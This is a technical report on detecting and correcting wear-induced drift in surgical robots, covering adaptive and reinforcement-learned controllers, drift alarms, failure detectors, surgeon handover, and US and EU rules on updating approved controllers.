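This refit corrected for a seal rather than a stretched cable, and used only one instrument. But Wu and colleagues expect that instruments of the same type will behave differently from one another, and that cleaning and sterilisation may change them. They propose adapting to each instrument in the same way. To correct tip positions this way, a robot would need measurements of the tip, which its motors cannot provide.

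### Continuing to train the policy

The most extensive change is to keep training the policy itself. In reinforcement learning, a policy tries actions and receives a score for each, and the software changes its weights to raise the expected score:

*θ* ← *θ* + *η*∇*Q*(*s*, *π*(*s*))

Here *s* is the robot's measured state, *π*(*s*) is the action the policy outputs, *Q* is a second network's estimate of the score that will follow, and *η* is the step size.

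*Hybrid Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Sensorless, High-Precision Force Regulation* (Fazzari, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to control the jaws of a da Vinci Xi instrument. The jaws had to keep a constant grip of about 12.6 N, suitable for holding a needle, while swinging back and forth. The policy sets the voltages of two motors a thousand times a second.

The policy was trained in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the motors, cables and jaws. A slow planning program first found good voltages for about a thousand movements, and the policy learned offline from the resulting three million steps. In the online stage, it ran for another 200,000 steps and learned from the results.

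Fazzari and colleagues describe running the whole online stage in the digital twin. At one millisecond per step, it covered 200 seconds of simulated operation. They used the real instrument only for testing, where it performed ten movements five times each with an average force error of 3.84 percent. In simulation, the error in a typical run was 1.16 percent.

Fazzari and colleagues then adjusted the friction and cable stiffness in the digital twin and trained the policy further. In a second round of hardware tests, the average error was 3.24 percent. Wear changes both properties, so the same procedure might help with an ageing instrument. But a person made the adjustments, and the improvement was small compared with the range of results in each round. Fazzari and colleagues leave long-term changes in the cables to future work.

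Moving the online stage to hardware would also require a score, which in simulation depended on the exact grip force and jaw angle. A da Vinci instrument has no sensor at the jaws to measure them. The policy also took the grip force error as an input, and Fazzari and colleagues do not explain where this value came from in the hardware tests.

### When tissue looks like a slack cable

A controller that compares only the command with the camera image can mistake resisting tissue for a slack cable.

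Suppose tissue resists with a force of 1 N, which bends a da Vinci shaft by about 1.3 mm at a depth of 200 mm. A controller that corrects 10 percent of each error will have built up a correction of 0.85 mm after ten pulls. When the surgeon releases the tissue, the tool overshoots by 0.85 mm, and the controller takes about seven free movements to halve that error.

Motor torque can help separate the two causes, because tissue increases the load on the motor while slack briefly reduces it. Wu and colleagues suggest a rule based on this. If the measured torque differs only slightly from the prediction, the controller treats the tool as moving freely and updates its model. If the difference is large, it treats the tool as being in contact and does not update the model. They proposed the rule for changes in the gas pressure that inflates the patient's abdomen, but did not test it.

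Contact with soft tissue is hard to detect. Even after correction, Wu and colleagues' networks typically estimated a force of 0.4 to 0.7 N in two of the three directions when nothing touched the tool. At 1.3 mm per newton, a real push of that size would bend the shaft by roughly 0.5 to 0.9 mm, so tissue could move the tip by more than half a millimetre and the force would still be indistinguishable from estimation error. Rising cable friction also makes the motor work harder, and a controller using this rule might treat the friction as contact and never learn to correct for it. A safer approach is to learn only when the camera shows the tool clear of all tissue, although this leaves fewer measurements to learn from.

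### Motions that hide the faulty joint

A controller can also learn corrections that work in routine movements but misjudge how worn each joint is. Suppose two joints with parallel axes each turn by 20 degrees in a routine movement, but wear has made the first joint fall 10 percent short. The tool turns by 38 degrees instead of 40. The controller may estimate that both joints fall 5 percent short, which would also give 38 degrees. Its corrections then work for every movement of this type, but when a rare manoeuvre needs a 20-degree turn from the first joint alone, the tool falls about one degree short.

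With adaptive control, the tool can also follow its target perfectly while the controller's estimates are wrong, since the method's proof does not rule this out. In simulation, Richter and colleagues tried to estimate every joint error and the camera calibration separately. The software located the tip reasonably well, but its estimates of the hidden joints and the calibration were off by as much as 5 degrees and 14 mm.

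Test motions before surgery can reveal which joint is causing errors. The robot moves one joint at a time over much of its range, with the tool touching nothing, while a sensor measures the result, as in Zhang and colleagues' eight-direction sweep. The endoscope alone cannot separate all the errors, so the robot needs either another sensor or a controller that corrects the combined error without assigning it to a joint.

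### Forgetting rare manoeuvres

A policy that keeps training on recent operations can lose skills it has not used lately. Its skills share the same weights, and training on the new data does not penalise changes that spoil an old skill. If a surgeon has to control a certain type of bleeding in one operation out of 200, there is a 78 percent chance that the last 50 operations include no example of it.

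Jayasinghe, Gontero and Trivedi measured this kind of forgetting in *When Robots Sleep* (2026), using a simulator of da Vinci suturing. One policy learned five steps of a stitch in turn: approaching with the needle, placing it, inserting it, grasping it again and pulling it out. At each stage, it received demonstrations of only the current step.

Their remedy is to alternate learning with offline "sleep", during which the robot does not move. After each step, the software saves a frozen copy of the policy and a set of camera images and robot readings. During sleep, it adjusts the current policy to match what each frozen copy would do in the saved situations. In simplified form, the update is

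*θ* ← *θ* − *η*[Σ *w*ᵢ∇*L*ᵢ(*θ*) + *λ*(*θ* − *θ*₀)].

*L*ᵢ is the difference between the current policy and frozen copy *i*. The weights *w*ᵢ keep any single skill from dominating. The last term pulls the policy towards *θ*₀, its state after the previous sleep. The software uses this term only when needed.

| Training | Average success on all five steps | Change on earlier steps since learning them |
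|---|---|---|
| One step after another | 37% | −71.3 points |
| With sleep between steps | 41% | −33.8 points |
| All five steps together | 51% | −12.5 points |

Sleep halved the forgetting, but average success rose by only four percentage points. Training on everything together worked best, which is a reason to keep old recordings where privacy rules and storage allow. The experiment covered new skills in a simulator, without mechanical wear.

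Protecting old behaviour with frozen copies of the policy has a drawback when the machine wears, because the copies also preserve the old compensation for its errors. If a copy learned to command 37 degrees to bring a joint to 40, it will keep pulling the policy back towards 37 after the joint's error has changed. A controller can avoid this by freezing the policy and adapting only a small correction between its commands and the motors. The skills stay intact because the policy's weights never change, and a correction learned in routine work can also help in a rare manoeuvre, provided the controller has attributed the fault to the right joint.

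### Exploration and limits on updates

Reinforcement learning needs exploration, trying actions that may turn out worse than the usual ones. Fazzari and colleagues found that training from scratch was unstable and failed often, so they started from the planner's examples. Even in the online stage, they added random noise to the motor voltages. The simulation ended a run whenever the grip force was off by more than 2.5 N, which counted as dropping the needle. A dropped needle harms no one in a simulator, but deliberately risking one in a patient is unacceptable. Exploration therefore belongs in simulation or on practice tissue. The other methods can learn from movements the robot would make anyway or from test motions outside the patient.

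Engineers can also limit how fast and how far a correction may change. In the tissue example, a limit of 0.005 mm per movement would keep the false correction after ten pulls to 0.05 mm instead of 0.85 mm, and the controller could still learn about seven times as fast as the loaded RAVEN-II shoulder drifted. A limit on the total correction protects against errors that build up over many movements, but it has to be tight to be useful. Zhang and colleagues limited their network's correction to 25 mm in each direction, which would stop an absurd output but could still allow a dangerous one.

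A limit that lets the controller adapt only slowly would prevent it from adjusting to a new instrument, whose error may differ from the previous one's by several millimetres. The da Vinci can identify the instrument on each arm, so a controller could store a separate correction for each instrument and load it whenever that instrument is attached.

Changes to a network's weights are harder to limit, because a small change can alter the robot's behaviour in situations that nobody has checked. The cautious policy is to record data during an operation and update the weights only afterwards, so that engineers can test the new version on old recordings, including rare manoeuvres, before anyone uses it. This policy leaves drift during an operation uncorrected. At the rate of the loaded RAVEN-II shoulder, that drift would reach about 0.5 mm in two hours. Sterilisation may also change the instrument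 after the update, so the robot would still need a short test motion before the next patient.

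## How can dangerous drift be noticed in time?

A short test motion before each operation would reveal drift that has built up since the last one. Between tests, the robot needs other signs that its mechanism has changed.

Drift itself rarely requires a quick reaction. At the drift rate of the loaded RAVEN-II shoulder, an alarm that comes ten minutes late adds less than 0.05 mm of error at the tip. But a snapped cable or a miss during a cut requires a reaction within about a second. An alarm designed for one of these time scales tends to work badly for the other.

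### What a robot can monitor

| Signal | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the predicted and seen tool position | Stretch, backlash, a bent shaft, a bumped camera | Errors while the tool is out of view, and which of these causes is responsible |
| Motor current or torque | Rising friction, a jammed or broken drive, contact with tissue | Stretch that leaves friction unchanged |
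| Cable tension | A snapped or slack cable | A joint that has turned while both cables stay tight |
| Disagreement among several models | Situations unlike the training data | Errors that all the models share |
| Unfamiliar images | Blood, a stray needle, a misplaced object | A worn tool that looks normal |
| Task progress | Any fault that stops the task | Drift that has not yet caused a failure |

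The gap between predicted and observed position is the only direct measure of drift. The other signals detect its causes or consequences, and some respond only to sudden changes. *Detecting cable breakage on cable driven tools* (2024), a US patent, describes a system that disables a motor when three values all exceed their limits: the error in the cable's tension, how fast the tension is changing, and how fast the error in the cable's extension is changing. Two of these conditions require rapid change, so a cable that stretches over months would not trigger the shutdown.

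The method in a patent application, *Anomaly Detection in Instruments in a Surgical Robotic System* (2024), is better suited to gradual change. A learned model predicts the normal cable force from the instrument's position and load, and the system compares this with the actual force. Rising friction should widen the difference. However, friction along a long cable makes the tension at the motor an unreliable measure of the tension at the tool. *A tension sensor array for cable-driven surgical robots* therefore proposes miniature sensors at the far end of the instrument.

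### Adding up small errors

Suppose a robot moves blocks between pegs, and wear adds 0.01 mm to its miss with every transfer. An alarm with a fixed limit of 2 mm goes off at about transfer 200. A cumulative-sum test, a standard method in factory quality control, can give a much earlier warning because it adds up misses that are too small to matter on their own:

*S*(*n*) = max(0, *S*(*n* − 1) + *e*(*n*) − *k*)

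Here *e* is the miss on transfer *n*, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary error. The sum cannot fall below zero, so a long run of accurate transfers does not delay a later alarm. The alarm goes off when *S* exceeds a limit *h*. The table uses *k* = 0.25 mm and *h* = 2.5 mm, and assumes that the camera measures each miss perfectly.

| Transfer | Miss | Added to the sum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25 mm | 0.00 mm | 0.00 mm |
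| 30 | 0.30 mm | 0.05 mm | 0.15 mm |
| 40 | 0.40 mm | 0.15 mm | 1.20 mm |
| 46 | 0.46 mm | 0.21 mm | 2.31 mm |
| 47 | 0.47 mm | 0.22 mm | 2.53 mm |

The alarm goes off at transfer 47, when the miss is still less than half a millimetre. A second sum, with the signs reversed, would detect drift in the opposite direction.

Both constant and growing errors can trigger the test's alarm. A harmless constant offset of 0.3 mm would set it off after about 50 transfers, so the software should measure each miss relative to the average miss just after calibration.

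### Noise and false alarms

Measurements scatter, so a cumulative sum can reach its limit by chance. The table shows how often this happens on a robot that has not drifted, assuming that the scatter follows a bell curve and the measurements are independent. The cumulative-sum figures come from a standard approximation.

| Typical scatter | Transfers per false alarm, cumulative sum | Transfers per false alarm, fixed 2 mm limit |
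|---|---|---|
| 0.25 mm | billions | practically unlimited |
| 0.5 mm | about 940 | about 32,000 |
| 1.0 mm | about 27 | about 44 |

Doubling the scatter cuts the average interval between false alarms from 940 transfers to 27. At ten seconds per transfer, the interval falls from 2.6 hours to less than five minutes, which makes a tolerable alarm useless.

Raising the limit makes false alarms much rarer and delays the real alarm only slightly. With a scatter of 0.5 mm, raising the limit from 2.5 mm to 4 mm extends the interval between false alarms from 940 to about 19,000 transfers. In the noise-free calculation, the real alarm comes at transfer 53 instead of transfer 47. The delay is short because a growing error adds more to the sum with every transfer.

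In surgery, successive errors are often related. If tissue bends the shaft for a minute, it shifts every measurement in that minute the same way. Both the test and a learning controller should therefore use only measurements taken while the tool touches nothing.

### How adaptation hides wear

A controller that learns from its misses can keep this alarm from going off. Suppose it corrects 10 percent of each miss while wear adds the same 0.01 mm per transfer. The remaining miss settles at 0.1 mm, well below the allowance. Without noise, the sum stays at zero indefinitely, even though the stored correction has grown to 2.9 mm after 300 transfers.

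The robot is still accurate, but only because of the correction. If a restart erases the stored correction, the tool misses by 3 mm on the next movement. The cable may also be close to breaking, and measuring the robot's accuracy would not show this.

The correction therefore needs a limit. In this example, a limit of 1.5 mm would trigger an inspection at about transfer 160. Monitoring how fast the correction grows also helps, because a sudden acceleration may mean that wires in the cable have begun to snap. The correction may also grow because somebody has bumped the camera, so growth alone does not prove that a cable has stretched.

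Visual servoing hides wear in the same way, because the tool reaches its target however far off it started. The wear still shows in the size of the camera-based corrections. In the experiment by Paradis and colleagues, one worn instrument needed clearly larger corrections than another, although both completed almost every transfer. A hospital could log these corrections for each instrument at no extra cost.

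### A real drift that a fast alarm missed

Tests of alarms on real gradual drift are very rare. The clearest test comes from a security study, *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026), in which Zhang, Afroze and colleagues examined how small a deliberate change to the robot's data a monitor could detect. They used Peng and colleagues' recordings of a RAVEN-II, including the six-hour runs.

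Their fast monitor is a neural network that processes joint positions and motor torques in windows of 227 milliseconds. They added artificial errors to the recorded joint positions and looked for the smallest error that gave an altered window a 90 percent chance of scoring higher than a normal one. This was 0.019 degrees for a sudden jump and 0.174 degrees for an error that grew gradually within the window.

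The shoulder's real drift was far slower. Under the 500 g load, the gap between its reported and true position grew by 0.8 degrees over six hours, which is about 0.000008 degrees per window. The fast monitor missed it, and lowering the alarm threshold would not have helped, because ordinary variation within a window is about ten thousand times larger than the drift. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a simple model of torque and motion to the first hour, but its residual did not change significantly during the rest of the run.

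Hourly comparison with an external encoder revealed the drift. The error also rose and fell with the difference between two other motor positions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this relation to a shared cable path. Its slope differed by only 6 percent between the loaded and unloaded runs, which suggests that a robot might be able to estimate its cable stretch from motor readings. But the offset shifted by 0.121 degrees between the runs, so the robot would still need an occasional external check. The team tested the relation on one joint, with six hourly points per run.

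False alarms would also accumulate quickly, because the study's fast monitor makes 15,850 decisions an hour. If one normal window in a thousand set off the alarm, the surgical team would hear about 16 false alarms an hour. To limit them to one every ten hours, the monitor could raise a false alarm at most once in 158,500 decisions. Although the network ranked altered windows above normal ones well, it had no reliable detection limit for any of the error patterns at the false-alarm rates that the data allowed Zhang and colleagues to examine.

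### Monitors for unsafe motions

Most monitoring research on surgical robots concerns sudden faults and human mistakes. *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Yasar and Alemzadeh, 2020) describes a monitor with two stages. One network recognises the current gesture, such as pushing a needle through tissue, and a second network, trained for that gesture, detects faulty motion. The second network is specific to the gesture because a movement that is safe in one gesture can be dangerous in another.

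They tested it on two data sets. In a RAVEN-II simulator, they altered the position or jaw angle 651 times during block transfers, which caused 498 dropped or unreleased blocks. The other was JIGSAWS, a public collection of surgeons' training exercises on a da Vinci. They labelled 144 of 793 suturing gestures in it as faulty. The F1 score combines missed faults and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

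| Test | F1 | Average delay after the error | Errors detected early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block transfer, simulated faults | 0.88 | 1,693 ms | 28% |
| Suturing, human errors | 0.76 | 57 ms | 44% |

The delays varied widely around their averages, with a standard deviation of more than five seconds for block transfer and about one second for suturing. The computation took only 2 to 3 milliseconds, so a faster computer would hardly shorten the delays.

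In later work by the group, *Runtime Detection of Executional Errors in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, Li, Hutchinson and Alemzadeh (2022) improved the detection of human errors by comparing each motion with known normal examples instead of judging it alone. This raised the F1 score on the JIGSAWS dataset from about 0.87 to 0.95 when they trained a separate model for each gesture on two tasks together.

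Neither study tested wear, and both monitors can miss it because they rely on the robot's own position data, which on a real robot come from the motor encoders. If a slack cable leaves the jaw 2 mm short of its target, those data still show a normal movement. Roodabeh, Li and Alemzadeh (2026), in *Real-Time Multimodal Activity-Aware Error Detection in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, add video, which can show where the tool actually went. They improved F1 by up to 5 percent on JIGSAWS and 16.6 percent on a set of 48 videos from real operations, but these gains were also in detecting surgeons' errors.

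### Failure detectors for learned policies

A learned policy can fail in more ways than engineers can list in advance. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, therefore trained a detector only on successful demonstrations. It takes four recent images and the next four commands, and scores how poorly the resulting image fits what normally follows. Each check covers a little less than a second on the real dVRK. The alarm threshold is the highest score from 19 successful runs of the policy.

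The detector was tested on four tasks, two in simulation and two on the dVRK, with 320 failed and 80 successful runs. Two kinds of failure resemble the effects of wear. In one, the simulated robot moved too far or not far enough in response to commands, and motion along one axis also caused motion along another. In the other, the tool was constantly pushed to one side. The table compares the detector with alternatives based on other signals.

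| Detector | Altered response | Sideways bias, simulated | Sideways bias, real | All failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and commands, instrument camera | 20/20 | 20/20 | 10/10 | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| Images and commands, fixed camera | 2/20 | 1/20 | 2/10 | 46.2% | 0% |
| Images without commands, instrument camera | 11/20 | 20/20 | 10/10 | 83.4% | 3.8% |
| Unfamiliar images, instrument camera | 6/20 | 0/20 | 10/10 | 61.9% | 2.5% |
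| Disagreement among three policies | 3/20 | 0/20 | 1/10 | 32.2% | 2.5% |
| General vision-language model, fixed camera | 1/20 | 3/20 | 0/10 | 20.3% | 12.5% |

The clearest sign of drift is a change in how the robot responds to commands. Checking for unfamiliar images caught only six of the 20 cases, and checking for disagreement among the policies caught only three. Comparing images over time from a camera on the instrument caught 11, and including the commands in the comparison caught all 20. With a fixed camera, even including the commands caught only two, which is a problem because hospitals rarely have cameras on their instruments.

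When the instrument-camera detector caught a failure, the alarm came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began. For the altered response, the delay was 1.06 seconds.

All of these errors were large enough to make the task fail, and Huang and colleagues introduced the two wear-like ones through software. Gradual wear would raise the score slightly in every run, long before anything failed. The detector might detect this if its threshold had been set with a new instrument. But if staff reset the threshold using successful runs on a worn instrument, the wear would become part of the detector's baseline. Huang and colleagues did not try averaging the scores over many runs and applying a cumulative-sum test, which would be a natural extension.

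Disagreement between models was a poor warning sign in the study below, but it works better when the situation itself is unfamiliar. In *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025) had five networks propose how a da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK) robot should move a piece of tissue into a desired shape. The amount of disagreement hardly predicted success, but the change in disagreement after the robot's first step did, perhaps because a step in the right direction makes the rest of the task easier to judge.

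In 40 trials on chicken and beef, the robot would have failed 21 times on its own. An alarm based on disagreement about position caught 19 of these failures and interrupted four of the 19 trials that would have succeeded. Adding a second alarm for disagreement about rotation caught one more failure but caused five more false alarms. Thompson and colleagues weigh the two kinds of mistake by minimising

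missed failures + *p* × false alarms,

where *p* is the chance that a false alarm causes a failure elsewhere by distracting the surgeon. By this rule, the second alarm is worth having only if *p* is below one in five.

Some researchers filter anomalies to reduce false alarms. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) passes each anomaly to a vision-language model, which discards those that look harmless. Such a filter could discard early signs of drift, because a miss of half a millimetre looks harmless.

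### What to do after an alarm

The right response depends on how quickly the error is growing and what the tool is doing. If the error is small and growing slowly, the robot can slow down to make more camera-based corrections per millimetre. It can also stop making cuts and punctures while continuing with steps it can repeat.

If the error is large or sudden, the robot should stop, though stopping is not always safe. Jaws that hold a bleeding vessel should stay closed, and a needle halfway through tissue should stay where it is. If a cable has snapped, the motor may be unable to hold the joint, and disabling the motor will not secure whatever the jaws were holding.

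Retracting the tool makes sense when it holds nothing and has a clear path. The safest direction is usually straight back along the shaft. On the Berkeley dVRK, the joint that slides the instrument was far more accurate than the wrist. But a person should be watching if the robot retracts a bent wrist through a narrow cannula.

Once the tool is out of the patient, a short test motion can show whether recalibration removes the error. If the error soon returns, the instrument needs replacing. If the error remains with a new instrument, the cause is probably in the arm or the camera.

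### Handing over to the surgeon

A surgeon is an excellent backup when drift is moderate, since even novices can steer an uncalibrated dVRK by eye. But a surgeon who has only been watching has not adapted to the worn instrument and may make a few clumsy movements at first. If a cable has snapped, taking control of that instrument will help little.

In the tissue experiment by Thompson and colleagues, a person took over by teleoperation after each alarm and finished the task. Every takeover succeeded, and the share of failed trials fell from 52.5 to 5 percent. The alarm had missed the two remaining failures. However, the operator was ready to step in, the tissue was not alive, and the study does not report takeover times. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) proposes a similar handover for suturing.

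Better evidence on timing comes from driving. *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues, 2025) cites takeover times of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when there is no immediate danger. The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) also reports a very broad range in a driving simulator, and advises designers to plan for the range as well as the average.

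A surgical tool moving at 10 mm per second would travel 19 mm in 1.9 seconds and 257 mm in 25.7 seconds. A robot therefore cannot rely on the surgeon to stop it, and has to stop or hold its position before handing over control to the surgeon.

Levendovics and colleagues attached a steering wheel to the hand controls of a da Vinci console for a driving experiment. Fifteen drivers kept their heads outside the console and typed a text message while a simulated car drove itself. After 40 to 60 seconds, an alarm sounded three seconds before the car reached a pedestrian, who was in its path in some scenarios and on the pavement in others. Researchers could run the same experiment with a simulated operation, replacing the pedestrian with a tool that has begun to miss its target.

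The console already has a sensor that detects whether the surgeon is looking into it, and the robot could use that signal to pause autonomous work whenever the surgeon looks away. That would shorten the handover but not ensure that the surgeon was paying attention. Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, call handover in an emergency one of the most serious concerns about autonomous surgical systems, and warn that automation in other fields has made operators rely on it more. How to alert the surgical team safely is also unsettled, as *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery* (2019) acknowledged.

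### Testing in simulated operating rooms

Alarms need to be tested without waiting for rare failures in real patients. *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (Health Data Management, 2026) describes an alternative that researchers at Johns Hopkins University are developing. They build a 3D digital copy of an operating room from recordings, and can then vary the camera position, the lighting and the objects in the way. After many trials in software, they run the chosen version on a physical robot in a mock operating room. Their example was a humanoid robot that clears away bottles after an operation.

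A simulated operating room could run thousands of operations in which the robot's joint errors grow at different speeds. Engineers could count false alarms over hundreds of simulated hours, more than any laboratory could run on real hardware, and check whether the drift alarm still works when blood covers the lens or tissue bends the instrument's shaft. A physical mock operating room could then test how a surgeon who has been supervising for two hours responds to an alarm that may be false while a nurse is asking a question, which software alone can't reproduce.

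The results would depend on how engineers simulated the wear. Nobody has measured how a typical instrument drifts from first use to last, so they would have to guess whether the error grows steadily or in jumps. A cumulative-sum alarm that works perfectly on steady simulated drift could be too slow for a cable that loses a millimetre in a single pull.

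## May a surgical robot's controller change after approval?

An alarm may show that a robot's calibration is out of date, but correcting the calibration changes how an approved medical device behaves. Regulators approve a device based on tests of a particular version, so whether the controller may change later depends largely on whether anyone can test the change before it affects a patient.

A *locked* controller keeps the parameters it had at approval. A controller *updated at intervals* is locked between releases, and engineers can test each new version before a surgeon uses it. A controller that *changes during use* adjusts its own parameters as it works, so an untested change may affect the patient.

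A locked controller can still adjust to each instrument. The network that inferred each catheter's condition from a short test sweep did so with fixed weights, so a regulator could test it as a single version.

### The US route: approving changes in advance

A US manufacturer normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022 the law has allowed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in its application, the FDA reviews them with the device, and the manufacturer can then make them without applying again. Plans are optional, as an FDA official quoted by RAPS pointed out, but they can reduce the number of follow-up applications.

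The current guidance for devices that use AI is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still need a new application, according to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. A plan has three parts, which the FDA's December 2024 issue of the guidance, since replaced, describes in detail:

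- The *description of modifications* lists a limited number of specific changes, how often they will happen, and whether software or people will make them.
- The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against fixed pass marks and release it. If a change fails its test and the failure cannot be resolved, the manufacturer records the failure and does not make the change.
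- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

A plan can include automatic changes and changes specific to one device. In the 2024 issue, the FDA says it will consider automatic changes, but notes that they add complexity and suggests "boundaries or guardrails" to define their range. The manufacturer has to explain which local conditions justify any local changes. Updates can range in frequency from less than once a year to continuous. None of this guarantees approval, and the FDA advises manufacturers to discuss automatic updates with it before applying.

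None of the six worked examples in the 2024 issue involves a surgical robot. The closest is software that recommends ventilator settings, which the manufacturer retrains for certain patients at particular sites. The manufacturer needs no new application if it follows the protocol, but does need one if it has to judge the results against a reference standard other than the one in the plan. By the same logic, a robot's plan that specified a depth camera for measuring the tool would not cover an optical tracker, even a more accurate one.

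If a manufacturer departed from its plan, the device would generally count as "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA could seek to seize it or stop its sale.

### Europe: two laws and a pending reform

In the European Union, a surgical robot needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess devices. Under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), the manufacturer needs the notified body's approval for changes that could affect the device's safety or performance. The regulation has no explicit equivalent of the US plan.

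The EU's AI Act adds a second set of requirements. AI counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of a device that a notified body must assess, and it must then meet requirements on risk management, logging, human oversight and accuracy, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. These duties do not yet apply. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved their start date to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

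Article 43 of the AI Act has a provision similar to the US plan. A high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. But if a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the manufacturer defined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

The Act also has a grace period for systems already on the market. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the amendment clarified the grace period's scope. These systems come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly after the start date. Manufacturers therefore have a reason not to update an older robot's software, even when an update would make the robot more accurate.

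The MDR may soon change too. On 16 December 2025 the European Commission published a reform proposal that would sort device changes into those a manufacturer can make without reporting them, those it must report but can make without approval, and those that need approval first. The manufacturer and the notified body could also agree on a change control plan where appropriate, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025). A Commission official told RAPS that such plans could cover changes to software, including AI.

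The proposal would also exempt medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk requirements unless the Commission later applied specific ones to them, as Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains. The reform is not yet law, but the European Parliament's health committee voted on it on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

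### The safety standard

IEC 80601-2-77, first published in 2019, is the international safety standard for robotically assisted surgical equipment. It supplements IEC 60601-1, the general standard for medical electrical equipment. Both use the term *essential performance* for a clinical function whose loss or decline beyond a set limit would create an unacceptable risk.

Under the general standard, the manufacturer identifies these functions through risk analysis and sets their limits. For a robot that cuts or sutures on its own, tool-tip position would be an obvious candidate. If the manufacturer set a limit of 1 mm, the robot would have to stay within it as its cables aged, whether or not its software changed. The standard therefore gives the manufacturer a reason to control drift, but does not specify whether to recalibrate the robot or retire instruments earlier.

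### One case: new wrist offsets before each operation

Before each operation, a robot could hold its instrument in front of a camera and measure how far two wrist joints are from their reported angles. It would store one correction for each joint, up to 5 degrees in either direction, and keep both corrections fixed until the operation is over. The policy that chooses the movements would never change.

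With a jaw tip 10 mm from the joint, a correction of 5 degrees moves the tip by about 0.9 mm. The range limits the harm from a bad measurement, but if a joint is 5 degrees off and the software corrects by 5 degrees in the wrong direction, the tip misses by 1.7 mm. A range of 15 degrees would suit the worn dVRK in the Berkeley peg-transfer study better, but the worst miss would exceed 5 mm.

The table shows what a manufacturer might put in a plan. Most of the entries follow from the FDA's 2024 recommendations, but the numbers are only illustrative.

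| Task | Content |
|---|---|
| Specify | The two joints, the 5-degree range, the camera, when the measurement runs, and a pass mark of 0.5 mm at test positions not used to calculate the corrections |
| Test | Offsets across the whole range in both joints, on new and nearly expired instruments, after sterilisation, with a dirty lens, and with deliberately wrong measurements |
| Log | Instrument serial number and use count, software version, old and new corrections, remaining error, and whether the check passed |
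| Report | The result to the surgical team, trends across hospitals to the manufacturer, and dangerous malfunctions to the regulator |

Testing this controller is manageable because only two numbers change, one for each joint. Five values of each give 25 combinations, which engineers can try on real hardware. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of calibrations leave the tip outside the pass mark, they would need 299 independent calibrations without a failure.

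The FDA also asks whether there is a plan to return a device to a previous version after a bad update. Going back to earlier software does not restore a stretched cable to its previous length, so last month's corrections may be as wrong as the ones that just failed the check. A safer response is to replace the instrument or leave the steering to the surgeon.

Reporting deadlines depend on severity. In the US, manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a malfunction that would be likely to contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. The EU's general limit for serious incidents is 15 days, with shorter limits for the most severe. According to Baker McKenzie, the reform would extend the 15-day limit to 30 days for incidents that do not involve death, serious deterioration of health or a threat to public health.

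The wrist correction may not count as a change to the device. If the manufacturer included the routine in the original application and tested it over its whole range, running it could count as normal operation, like a laboratory scale setting itself to zero. A US plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a new application, so the robot might not need a plan. Calculating two offsets also may not count as AI. In that case the FDA's AI guidance would not apply, although the 2022 law also allows plans for devices without AI.

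What counts as AI is also uncertain in Europe. If the routine counts, it is unlikely to be exempt from the high-risk rules as a convenience feature. Taylor Wessing notes that the 2026 amendment exempts functions such as performance optimisation only if their failure would not endanger health or safety. A wrong wrist angle during a cut could clearly endanger the patient.

### Retraining the whole policy

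Suppose the manufacturer retrains the entire policy every month on each hospital's recordings. The FDA's 2024 guidance does not rule this out, since it lists retraining on new data among the changes a plan may include. But the manufacturer would have to keep test data separate from training data, compare each version with both the original and the previous one, and check the effect on the hardware.

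About 140 test sutures per version are enough to detect a drop in success from 95 to 85 percent. If ten hospitals each updated their controller monthly, they would need 16,800 test sutures a year, or 840 hours of testing at three minutes each. A policy could still pass after forgetting a rare manoeuvre that the test did not include.

Retraining can also take a device beyond its approved purpose. In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains a patient monitor and finds that it can now predict crises. The manufacturer needs a new application before it can advertise this ability, because the plan covered only better detection of crises. The same problem would arise if a suturing robot learned from hospital recordings how to seal blood vessels.

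### The dispute over locking

Locking the controller makes an accident easier to investigate. Engineers can load the version that was in use, give it the recorded inputs and see whether it issues the same command. Locking also makes tests repeatable, and a hospital that discovers a fault can warn every other hospital with that version. If each robot has its own policy, investigators need a copy of each policy, and a safety test on one robot is weak evidence about the safety of another.

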